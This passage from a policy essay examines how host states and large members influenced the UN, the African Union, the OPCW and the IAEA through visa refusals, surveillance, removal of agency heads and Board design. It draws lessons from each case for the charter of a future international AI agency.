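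Iran and Russia also had trouble getting officials to the Security Council. Neither Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, nor a Russian deputy foreign minister could attend a debate on the UN Charter that China called in May 2026, according to PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026). An American official, quoted anonymously in DZRH's *Russia says US did not grant visa for official*, referred questions about the Iranians' travel plans to Iran.

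Complaints have also come from countries with less obvious reasons than Iran and Russia to make the United States look bad. *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (Bociurkiw, 2026) reports that Uganda, which usually sends 30 to 50 officials to the Assembly's opening, could bring only five in 2026. At a debate that November, Sudan said its leader had also been refused, and Malaysia said the host's duties should not depend on its relations with the visitor's government, according to *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (News Made Clear, 2026).

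It is unclear whether visa refusals have become more common. UN spokesperson Farhan Haq said in May 2026 that he seemed to get questions about them slightly more often than he used to, but the General Assembly noted in 2025 that the percentage of visas not issued had fallen somewhat, without giving a figure. The State Department treats visa records as confidential, so outsiders can't check.

The remedies in the agreement have done little to help excluded delegates. Russia has pressed for arbitration for years without success, and an award would come long after the meeting. In 2019 Russia proposed holding the next session of the Assembly's disarmament committee in Geneva or Vienna, but the committee voted against it. Most delegations have permanent offices in New York and would bear the cost of moving for the sake of the few who couldn't get in. The founders of an AI agency could write a fallback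 into its charter, such as a rule that a meeting must move or go online whenever the host excludes a delegate.

### The attempt to close the PLO's office

The PLO had run an observer mission in New York since 1974, when the General Assembly invited the organization to take part in its work. In December 1987 Congress made it illegal for the PLO to maintain an office in the United States. The State Department had already told Congress that the headquarters agreement obliged the United States to let the mission stay, but Attorney General Edwin Meese decided that the new law required him to close it. He ordered it to close in March 1988, and when it stayed open the Justice Department sued.

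The UN wanted arbitration, but the United States refused, arguing that its own courts should deal with the matter first. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the United States had to arbitrate, and on 26 April the judges answered unanimously that it did. They relied on the principle that a state can't use its domestic law to escape a treaty. They did not rule on whether closing the mission would itself break the agreement, because that was for the arbitrators to decide.

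The American government still did not go to arbitration after the opinion. Edmund Palmieri, a federal judge in New York, ended the dispute on 29 June by ruling that the law did not apply to the mission. American courts assume that Congress does not mean to break a treaty unless it clearly says so, and Palmieri found no clear statement that it meant to override the headquarters agreement. In August the government decided not to appeal.

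The agreement protected the PLO's mission to the UN. It did not cover the PLO's information office in Washington, which had no connection with the UN. The State Department ordered that office to close in 1987, and the courts upheld the order. But the mission's protection depended on a US judge applying US law. If Congress had expressly ordered the mission to close despite the treaty, Judge Palmieri would probably have had to enforce the order. An organisation hosted by a state with weaker courts, or with courts that defer to the government on foreign policy, could not count on the same result.

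### Listening to delegates

In January 2003, when the United States was seeking Security Council votes to support an invasion of Iraq, Frank Koza, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), emailed its British counterpart, GCHQ. He asked for help with a surge in eavesdropping on Council members, to collect anything that might give American policymakers an advantage. He named Bulgaria and five of the six undecided members, leaving out Mexico. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the email, and the British newspaper the Observer published it on 2 March. British prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004.

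The United States never found enough votes, but the eavesdropping may have helped it stop a rival plan. Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, then Mexico's ambassador, later told the Observer that the six undecided members had met privately one evening to work on a compromise that would have given weapons inspectors more time. By his account, American diplomats, who already knew about the text, called the next morning and told them to drop it. He concluded that somebody had been listening. Another possibility is that one of the six governments told Washington. The United States would have opposed the compromise whenever it found out.

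In 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked thousands of the agency's documents. Citing them, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken the encryption on the UN's internal videoconferences in the summer of 2012. In about three weeks, the number of calls it could decrypt rose from 12 to 458. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also obtained Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's talking points before he met President Obama in April 2013. The UN said afterwards that American officials had promised not to monitor its communications, but they did not say whether they had done so before.

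Another of Snowden's documents describes how the NSA helped American diplomats before a June 2010 vote on sanctions against Iran. Susan Rice, the US ambassador, wanted to know how undecided members of the Security Council would vote. The NSA obtained legal authority to spy on the missions of Bosnia, Gabon, Nigeria and Uganda, and Rice reportedly said the intelligence showed her other countries' real positions and gave her the upper hand in negotiations. The resolution passed with 12 votes, including those of all four countries. It needed nine, so it would have fallen short only if all four had withheld their support. The surveillance may have affected what Rice offered them or how she worded the text, but nothing published shows that it changed the result.

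Hosting an organisation makes it easier to spy on. In 2015 the New York Times and ProPublica reported that AT&T, the American company that supplied the UN headquarters with internet service, had helped the NSA wiretap all of the building's internet traffic under a secret court order. A foreign intelligence service would have had to break into the network, whereas the American government could use an American court and an American supplier. States also spy on organisations they don't host. The United States intercepted calls of the IAEA's head in Vienna, and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had caught Chinese intelligence spying on the UN.

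### The building in Addis Ababa

The AU's headquarters opened in January 2012. The building was a gift from China that cost about $200 million, and a Chinese state company built and equipped it, including its computer systems. In January 2018, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that AU technicians had noticed in 2017 that data traffic peaked every night between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, the servers had been copying their contents to servers in Shanghai for five years. A later search reportedly found microphones in desks and walls.

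China's ambassador to the AU called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the AU's permanent staff, denied the allegations during a visit to Beijing. Rwandan president Paul Kagame, who chaired the AU that year, said he did not mind being spied on there but wished Africans had constructed the building themselves. The AU never published an investigation. Faki's denial has limited weight because he made it as a guest of China, an important donor. But nobody has published the traffic logs, and the allegations rest largely on unnamed officials, although the Financial Times found others who confirmed the story. Le Monde also reported that the AU had replaced its servers, turned down a Chinese offer to configure the new ones, and begun to encrypt its communications. These steps are some evidence that it had found a problem.

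In 2020 Reuters obtained an internal AU memo about a further breach. Japanese computer security specialists had warned the AU about suspicious traffic, and its technicians found that hackers were stealing footage from security cameras across the compound. The memo linked the hackers to a group that security researchers associate with China. The Chinese mission to the AU again denied involvement.

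China is neither the AU's host nor a member, but if the reports are correct, it had better access to the AU's files than Ethiopia is known to have had. A supplier of servers, cables and cameras can have as much influence over what stays private as the host country does. Even so, cheap buildings are hard to refuse, and China went on to build the headquarters of the AU's public health agency, which opened near Addis Ababa in 2023.

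Ethiopia's own powers as host are more like those of the United States. In February 2024, during a dispute with Ethiopia, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, accused Ethiopian security forces of trying to keep him from an AU summit. Ethiopia said his guards had tried to bring weapons into the building. He got in and used the occasion to condemn Ethiopia.

### Has hosting changed a decision?

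The clearest case came in 2026, when Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian ambassador to the UN, ran to be one of the General Assembly's vice-presidents. The post is modest, but vice-presidents sometimes chair meetings, and the State Department feared he might preside over a debate on the Middle East. In May it told American diplomats in Jerusalem to warn Palestinian officials that the United States might revoke their UN delegation's visas if he did not withdraw, according to NPR's *Palestinians drop bid for a senior U.N. role after U.S. pressure* (2026). He withdrew within days, and Lebanon's ambassador took his place.

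Mansour would probably have won. Regional groups usually agree on candidates for these posts beforehand, and 145 states had voted for Palestinian participation only eight months earlier. The visa threat also depended on hosting, because only a government that controlled the border could have expelled the delegation. But the United States had other ways to press him. Arab News' *Trump administration pressures Palestinian UN envoy* (2026) reports that he had given up a bid for the Assembly's presidency in February, after American lobbying, and the State Department's cable also warned of damage to relations with the Palestinian Authority. The visa threat may have been decisive, or it may only have been the last of several pressures.

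Ethiopia appears to have changed a staffing decision at the AU. In November 2020, shortly after war broke out in its Tigray region, the Ethiopian defence ministry complained to the AU that the organisation's head of security, an Ethiopian, was disloyal to his country. Moussa Faki, the chair of the AU Commission, dismissed him. Another member might have lobbied against one of its own nationals, but Ethiopia, as the host, could also have arrested him when he was outside AU premises.

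Neither case involved a resolution or a finding, and no published evidence shows that visa refusals or spying changed a resolution or finding at the UN or the AU. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because successful eavesdropping leaves few traces and there is no record of the amendments that absent delegates would have proposed.

An AI agency would be more exposed to interference by its host than the General Assembly is. A president can give a speech by video, but specialists who test an unreleased model might have to work on secure machines at the agency's offices. A host, whether China in Shanghai or the United States in New York, could therefore influence who did the testing by refusing visas to a rival's specialists. The agency's servers might also hold test results, or even copies of the models, that would be worth far more to an intelligence service than a delegate's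 view on sanctions. Putting the agency in a small country with no leading AI company would reduce the host's temptation to interfere, but the agency would still need to buy its own equipment and have specialists from several rival countries inspect it.

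## Removing an agency's head: the chemical weapons watchdog in 2002 and the IAEA in 2005

A member that can't control an organisation's decisions directly may still be able to replace the person who runs it. The United States had to wait until Boutros Boutros-Ghali's first term was ending to veto a second, but in April 2002 it persuaded the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to dismiss their director-general, José Bustani, three years before his term ended. Soon afterwards it tried and failed to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term as head of the IAEA. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, pushed hard for both efforts.

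### The case against Bustani

The OPCW, based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that states destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led it since it opened in 1997. Members re-elected him by acclamation in May 2000, a year ahead of schedule. *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), an OPCW file of letters that Bustani circulated, quotes Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, calling the OPCW's record "very impressive" in February 2001.

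In January 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall Bustani, and Brazil replied that it had no say in the matter. Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea took part in these early private efforts, according to a US official quoted in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). On 28 February the United States asked Bustani directly to resign, and he refused.

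They accused him of running up a deficit, giving members unreliable financial information and demoralising his staff. The OPCW could carry out only 55% of the inspections it had planned for 2002. Bustani blamed members, including the United States, for approving small budgets and then paying late. He added that auditors had found no mismanagement and that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by Washington.

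Trevor Findlay, who ran a London research group on arms control verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but also said that the OPCW's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired" (quoted in *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2002).

Bustani also damaged his own case. He had been telling governments that he was defending his office against one powerful member, the United States. But on 5 April he privately offered to replace his Australian deputy, who held the second-highest post, with an American of Washington's choice. The US representative, Donald Mahley, turned him down and read the offer aloud to the other members in his *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002).

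### Was Iraq the reason?

Bustani believed the real reason for his removal was Iraq. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have opened the country to his inspectors at a time when the Bush administration was saying Iraq had chemical weapons. If the inspectors had found none, the case for an invasion would have been weaker.

Bolton has always denied this. In the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, he says that Bustani was incompetent and "made that argument after we invaded". He is wrong about the timing, since Disarmament Diplomacy reported that a State Department official was already ridiculing the argument in March 2002, a year before the invasion. That same month, Bolton's office published a list of complaints accusing Bustani of seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq.

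Avis Bohlen, one of Bolton's deputies, told the Associated Press that Bustani's Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". But she also said the idea of removing him did not start with Bolton, and a colleague said the arms control bureau was already unhappy with Bustani's management. The Iraq initiative probably turned an existing grievance into a campaign to remove him. It is much less certain that Bustani could have obstructed the war, because Iraq, which did not join the treaty until 2009, might have stalled or refused to let inspectors in.

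### How a third of the members dismissed him

The United States first asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council for a vote of no confidence. The motion got 17 votes in favour and five against, with 18 abstentions. It failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's full membership.

The Americans then called a special session of the full membership, where a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", not counting abstentions. On 22 April 2002, 48 countries voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). The 48 were 87% of those voting but a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

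The two motions had different outcomes because the Council and the full membership counted votes differently. The Council's March motion would have passed with 77% under the rule for the full membership. The April motion would have needed 97 votes under the Council's rule, and it got half that. Bustani had warned governments beforehand that abstaining would help to remove him. If 18 of the 43 governments that abstained had voted no, he would have kept his job.

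Money may explain why so many abstained. Bustani said in his *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002) that the US contribution for 2002 was 12 million euros, about 22% of the budget, and that half was still unpaid. Diplomats said that the United States threatened to stop paying and warned that Japan and others would follow. The United States and Japan together provided almost half the budget. Three ambassadors asked to work out the dismissal's cost to the OPCW put it at 217,335 euros, far less than the US contribution.

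The British government gave a more respectable reason for voting with the Americans. It told parliament that Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members, and that the treaty's long-term viability came first (Hansard, 2002). This is a fair reason to replace a bad manager, but it also lets a large contributor create the crisis that justifies the dismissal, by withdrawing its confidence and threatening to withdraw its money.

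### What the judges could repair

The treaty doesn't mention dismissing a director-general mid-term, as the OPCW's legal adviser had told the Council in March. *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002), delivered the day after the vote, argues that members appoint the director-general, who "serves at their pleasure".

Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges rejected this argument and ruled the dismissal unlawful. They found the stated reasons "extremely vague". They reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, so members can't be free to end it at will. They accepted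 that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body.

The tribunal awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him for leaving, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. It formally set the dismissal aside, but he hadn't asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year. The OPCW had to pay, so all its members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had demanded. In October 2003 the members told their lawyers to seek a settlement and reserved the right to contest the amount, according to a report published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

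A large contributor can easily accept a penalty like this. An AI agency's charter could better protect the director by listing the grounds for dismissal, requiring a hearing before any vote, and requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members, so that abstentions would no longer help the accuser. It could also let a tribunal suspend a dismissal until the tribunal rules, since a judgment 15 months later comes too late to protect an investigation.

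### ElBaradei keeps his job

ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer and diplomat, had run the IAEA since 1997. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 he reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and American inspectors confirmed this after the war. US officials also thought him too soft on Iran. In public, they argued that nobody should lead a UN body for more than two terms. Pomper (2005), in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*, points out that this limit was a non-binding recommendation, and that ElBaradei's two predecessors had each served at least four terms.

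In December 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer 2004), in the Washington Post, revealed that the US government had dozens of intercepted phone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats, and that officials were searching them for material to use against him. Three officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some in the administration thought ElBaradei had improperly helped Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others saw ordinary telephone diplomacy. The revelation seems to have backfired. A European diplomat quoted in Dawn said it "only reinforces ElBaradei".

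Washington also needed somebody to run against ElBaradei. Its first choice, the Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer, declined, and two Japanese diplomats apparently did too. Possible candidates from Brazil and South Korea were at a disadvantage because the IAEA was investigating nuclear work in both countries. In *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*, Pomper (2005) reports a Western diplomat's explanation that nobody would stand without support but candidates had to stand to gather it. The deadline passed with ElBaradei as the only candidate.

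The United States dropped its opposition to Mohamed ElBaradei after Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice met him on 9 June 2005, and the IAEA's Board of Governors reappointed him by consensus four days later. A Western diplomat said Washington hoped for a tougher line on Iran in exchange, according to Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA*. ElBaradei said he and Rice had not discussed his election.

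### Why one campaign worked and the other didn't

| | OPCW, 2002 | IAEA, 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes needed to remove the head | Two-thirds of those voting | 12 of 35, to block reappointment |
| US share of the budget | 22% | About 25% |
| Close US allies | Most backed removal | France and Germany backed ElBaradei, and Britain was reluctant to oppose him |
| Successor | Found three months later | No candidate came forward |

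The voting rules favoured the United States more in the case it lost, so they can't explain why the outcomes differed. ElBaradei needed two-thirds of the Board to stay in office, so the United States and 11 others, a third of the Board, could have stopped him. A third of the chemical weapons watchdog's members also turned out to be enough to remove Bustani. The rules may have mattered in a different way, since governments could dismiss Bustani without agreeing on a successor, whereas few wanted to reject ElBaradei with nobody to replace him.

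The IAEA depended on American money slightly more than the OPCW did, so the size of the US share doesn't explain the different outcomes. But the OPCW was already short of cash, and the Bush administration wanted less from it than from the IAEA. In 2005 the administration was pressing other governments to act on Iran's nuclear programme, and the IAEA had the inspectors inside Iran. A threat to cut their funding would have hurt American policy too, and there were no reports that Washington made one.

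The positions of US allies best fit the two outcomes. The OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002) lists 24 countries that sponsored Bustani's dismissal with the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia. France abstained. Three years later, France and Germany supported ElBaradei. They were negotiating with Iran alongside Britain, so all three valued a cooperative IAEA. Linzer reports that Britain seemed unwilling to join what it saw as revenge over Iraq.

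ElBaradei's public standing probably made it harder for these allies to turn on him. Few people had heard of the OPCW, and in 2002 nobody could check whether Bustani was right about Iraq. By 2005 it was widely known that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq. His Nobel Peace Prize came that October, too late to have helped. These explanations overlap, and two cases aren't enough to separate them, but they suggest that the director of an AI agency would be most vulnerable to removal in its early years, when the agency is little known and events have not yet confirmed any of its findings.

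### Choosing a friend

ElBaradei stepped down in 2009. The race to succeed him came down to Yukiya Amano of Japan, whom the United States supported, and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. An abstention again decided the outcome. Minty had 12 of the Board's 35 votes in three early ballots, which left Amano with at most 23, one short of the two-thirds he needed. Then Argentina abstained, and 23 votes out of 34 were enough. Amano thanked American diplomats for their influence on Argentina, according to *IAEA/DG* (2009), a leaked confidential cable from the US Mission in Vienna.

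A second cable, the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009), became notorious when WikiLeaks published it in 2010. It reports Amano telling the US ambassador that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. He added he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which "correctly required him to be fair-minded and independent". A critic in the New Statesman (2011) took this as proof that he lacked ElBaradei's independence.

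The cable is weaker evidence than it looks. It is an American diplomat's summary of what Amano told the US government, which had just helped elect him. Amano may have been flattering his hosts, and the ambassador had reason to report a success. Much of what Amano said was also defensible. He wanted the IAEA to enforce Iran's legal obligations and leave negotiations to governments, which is a reasonable reading of its mandate.

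Supporting a candidate who shares one's views and lobbying Argentina are both ordinary electoral politics. The South African candidate's supporters also wanted a sympathetic director. Whether the agency was captured depends on what Amano did in office, and his record doesn't clearly show that it was. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the IAEA under Amano kept reporting for another year that Iran was staying within the agreement's main limits, which did not help the American case.

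Amano's private dealings over jobs are harder to defend. In the July cable he advises the Americans to keep the post of deputy for management, because they would never get it back if they gave it up, and offers them a senior position in nuclear security. In 2002 Mahley had denounced a similar offer from Bustani as a violation of the treaty's language and spirit. In 2009 the US mission's only complaint was that Amano's agenda might soon collide with the IAEA's bureaucracy, and it hoped to "shape Amano's thinking" before then. An AI agency could make such bargains harder by advertising senior posts and having a panel from several regions choose the shortlist.

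## Who governs the IAEA, and the developing countries' complaint

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which kept ElBaradei in office in 2005 and chose Amano in 2009, makes most of the agency's important decisions. Each of its 35 members has one vote, and none has a veto. But 13 of the seats go to countries because of their nuclear technology. Even before the agency opened, developing countries complained that the advanced countries would run it for themselves. An AI agency that reserved seats for countries because of their AI technology would invite the same complaint.

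### Writing the Statute

President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the UN in December 1953. The nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium, and the agency would pass it on to countries that wanted it for peaceful purposes such as electricity. The United States sent the Soviet Union an outline in March 1954. The Soviet government replied that peaceful reactors also produce material for bombs, and it wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. By September it was willing to treat the agency and the ban as separate questions.

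Meanwhile the Americans were preparing a draft with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa, all of which had either nuclear technology or uranium. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the US negotiators, describe these talks in *Atoms for Peace*. One proposal was to weight votes by contributions, as the IMF does, but the negotiators could not agree on how to value different kinds of nuclear material. They also rejected permanent seats for the leading atomic powers because they could find no lasting criteria. Their draft of August 1955 proposed a Board of 16, with only six members elected by the full membership.

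India, Brazil, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union joined the talks in February 1956. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" yet known, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the IAEA's archives. The enlarged group raised the number of Board seats to 23, ten of them elected.

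The Soviet Union did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy, and it supported India and other developing countries against inspections, as *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* recounts. But it wanted much the same Board as the United States did. In October 1955 it asked for permanent seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council. When more than 80 countries met in New York in autumn 1956 to approve the Statute, both superpowers opposed any change to the formula for the Board. The Soviet Union wanted to protect the special place the formula gave to Poland and Czechoslovakia.

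The conference could change the draft only by a two-thirds majority. *Observations on the IAEA Conference*, a confidential American memo of November 1956 in the National Security Archive, reports that the conference adopted about half of the 60 or so amendments it voted on, but none that the United States opposed. The memo recommends the two-thirds rule as a precedent for future conferences. But a proposal by Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria to guarantee two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East would have failed even under a simple majority, because the vote was tied at 26 to 26.

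### Bhabha's objection

The conference spent about half its debates on safeguards, which are the agency's inspections and accounting of nuclear material. Under the draft, a country would have to accept them only if it received material or other help through the agency. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, objected that the controls would therefore fall on countries without material and technology of their own, while countries that had both could do as they liked, including build bombs. India suggested that countries with weapons programmes should get no help from the agency, but nobody took up the suggestion.

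India also objected to the agency's control over plutonium, which reactors produce as a by-product. It feared that the Board might one day refuse a country the fuel its economy needed, for political or commercial reasons. The United States replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time, so stockpiles of it around the world would threaten peace. Under the compromise, countries could keep the plutonium they needed for research and for reactors they already had or were building, and would deposit the rest with the agency. India accepted this but called its acceptance probationary.

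In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, on a promise of peaceful use but without IAEA inspections. The test showed that the Americans had been right to worry about plutonium, and also supported Bhabha's argument that the controls would miss countries able to manage without the agency, as India by then could.

### Who sits on the Board

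Under the IAEA's current Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas. If an area has none of the ten, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. In practice this produces 13 designated seats. All IAEA members elect the other 22, most of them by area.

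| Area | Usual holders of the designated seats | Elected seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North America | United States, Canada | 0 |
| Western Europe | Britain, France, Germany and one other in rotation | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| Latin America | Argentina or Brazil | 5 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
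| Shared between several areas | None | 2 |

Elected members serve for two years and can't stand for immediate re-election to the same kind of seat. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again without limit, and eleven countries now keep their seats year after year. Mayhew reports that the United States acknowledged as early as 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

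The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", so the Board has some freedom to decide who qualifies. South Africa held the African seat for the agency's first 20 years. In 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa had far more nuclear technology and was secretly working on a bomb.

Approving a budget or choosing a director general takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Nearly everything else, including a finding that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, takes a simple majority, which is 18 votes if all 35 Board members vote.

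The United States and its allies normally hold 12 seats, or 15 if all three elected members from Eastern Europe belong to NATO. That is enough to block a budget, but they need a few more votes to condemn a country. Developing countries, including China, can hold up to 19 seats, enough for a majority if they vote together. The advanced countries therefore have reserved seats but can still be outvoted.

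### An amendment that never took effect

Members have enlarged the Board three times, most recently to make room for China, which joined the agency in 1984. In 1999 they agreed to enlarge it again, to 43 seats, by adding five designated seats and three elected ones. For the change to take effect, two-thirds of all members must accept it. The Board and the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, must also each approve, with 90% of the votes, a list assigning every country to an area.

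By 2025, 68 countries had accepted the amendment, out of the 120 needed. The number needed has risen by 24 since 2007 because the agency keeps gaining members, while fewer than two countries a year have accepted. Members also haven't agreed on the list, partly because Arab countries don't want Israel in the Middle East group. Twelve countries still belong to no group, so they can't stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent three decades trying to join a group before the Far East group admitted it in late 2025.

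Mayhew concludes that developing countries have generally pushed for a larger Board while developed ones have resisted or delayed. In a paper it circulated in the 1980s, the United States warned that a Board of 44 would find it harder to reach consensus. But Western resistance can't fully explain why the 1999 amendment has stalled. More than 100 members have not accepted it, far more than the number of rich countries in the agency, and they include most of the countries without a group. Some governments now regard the amendment as out of date.

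### "Most advanced" in AI

A similar rule for AI would give the United States and China seats for as long as they stayed ahead, but only one vote each. Which other countries got seats would depend on how the agency measured progress. Counting data centres would favour different countries from testing their best models, and at the IAEA the governments already on the Board choose the measure. In 1988 an IAEA working group examined six possible ways of sharing out seats, including population, nuclear power and financial contributions, and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor".

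The IAEA's rule also awards seats for what a country can do, whether or not it helps the agency. The 1955 draft reserved the designated seats for countries that contributed, but the next draft dropped this condition. At the 1956 conference, Denmark and Iran proposed making contributions count again, then withdrew the proposal. Under a similar rule at an AI agency, a government could take a reserved seat while refusing to let anyone test its companies' models. The agency's charter could prevent this by making access to those models a condition of the seat.

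### Inspections for some

The complaint grew stronger after 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested weapons before 1967, could keep them for the time being but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

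Two coalitions speak for developing countries at the IAEA. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), which has about 120 members, was formed by countries that stayed outside the Cold War alliances. The Group of 77 (G77), which has more than 130 members, concentrates on economic questions. In statements to the agency, they object that inspections are mandatory for countries without nuclear weapons but voluntary for the five recognised nuclear powers. They want secure funding for technical cooperation, the help with medicine, farming and electricity that attracted many of their members to the IAEA. They also oppose making voluntary measures mandatory and point out that the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

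The five nuclear powers voluntarily accept inspections at civilian sites they have offered. To save money, the IAEA visits only a few of these. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) describes the purpose of inspections as keeping nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons out of military programmes. On that view, there is little point in checking whether the United States is secretly making nuclear weapons, since it already makes them openly.

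The division also follows wealth less closely than the complaint suggests. Japan has long been among the most heavily inspected countries because it has a large nuclear industry and no weapons. About 100 countries, most of them poor, have so little nuclear material that simplified agreements suspend most of their inspections. West Germany, Italy and Japan raised similar objections in the 1960s, fearing that inspectors would put their industries at a disadvantage. The United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection partly to reassure them.

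Defenders of the system reply that countries without nuclear weapons gain the most from inspections, because they learn whether their neighbours are building such weapons. After years of mutual suspicion, Argentina and Brazil valued inspections enough to set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, alongside the IAEA's. The argument is weaker for Egypt, whose neighbour Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and has never had to accept inspections of all its nuclear sites.

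Exempting the leaders would make much less sense for AI. Nuclear inspections are meant to stop more countries from getting weapons, so they can be useful even if countries that already have weapons are exempt. An AI agency would mainly need to check the leaders' own models.

### Two budgets

Members pay for safeguards through their dues to the regular budget, which was about €400 million a year in the early 2020s, with roughly €150 million going to safeguards. Technical cooperation depends mainly on a voluntary fund with a target of about €90 million. In recent years, governments have usually paid around nine-tenths of the target or more. The G77 wants funding for technical cooperation to be "sufficient, assured and predictable", a phrase that regularly appears in the General Conference's resolutions.

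The complaint is accurate, but the gap is narrower than the two totals suggest. The regular budget also pays around €25 million a year for the staff who manage technical cooperation, and it funds scientific work that developing countries use. Safeguards also rely on voluntary contributions, many of them from the United States, and for decades poorer members paid a reduced share of safeguards costs.

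The voting rules give developing countries some leverage over funding, since they too have enough votes to block a budget. In 2003 the Board approved the first substantial increase in safeguards funding for well over a decade, as part of a package that also raised the target for technical cooperation. But governments can still withhold their contributions to technical projects they dislike, whereas they owe their share of inspection costs even when they object to an inspection.

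An AI agency would also have to choose which work to fund from its compulsory budget. Many governments would join less for the inspections than for help such as computing power, training and access to models. If the charter put testing in the compulsory budget and left this help to donors, developing countries would have the same complaint as the G77 from the start.

### Voluntary rules that buyers must accept

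After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Each country decides whether to sign. More than 140 have brought it into force, but some, including Brazil and Egypt, have long refused.

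Exporters have made the protocol harder to refuse. In 2005 Australia began requiring it of countries without nuclear weapons that wanted to buy its uranium. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their rules, made it a normal condition for buying uranium enrichment technology, with an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil. NAM is therefore right that a voluntary measure can become hard to avoid, but the pressure comes from exporters, and the IAEA's Board cannot impose the protocol. A country that controlled the supply of AI chips could likewise make inspections a condition of sale, even if the agency's charter allowed members to refuse them.

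The critics have a strong case on disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five powers has given up its weapons, and China is building more. The IAEA can do little about this because the treaty gives it no authority to enforce the promise to disarm. It does enforce other countries' promise not to build weapons, and governments that feel cheated by the lack of disarmament have less reason to accept new inspections.

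### The votes on Iran

The Board's votes on Iran in 2005 and 2006 tested whether developing countries' dislike of the system would lead them to vote together when the United States wanted to punish one of them. Inspectors had established that Iran, a member of NAM, had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. The Board had adopted earlier resolutions on the subject by consensus. On 24 September 2005 it voted that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, and on 4 February 2006 it voted to report the case to the Security Council.

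| | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005, whole Board | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 2005, NAM members | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 2006, whole Board | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 2006, NAM members | 8 | 3 | 5 |

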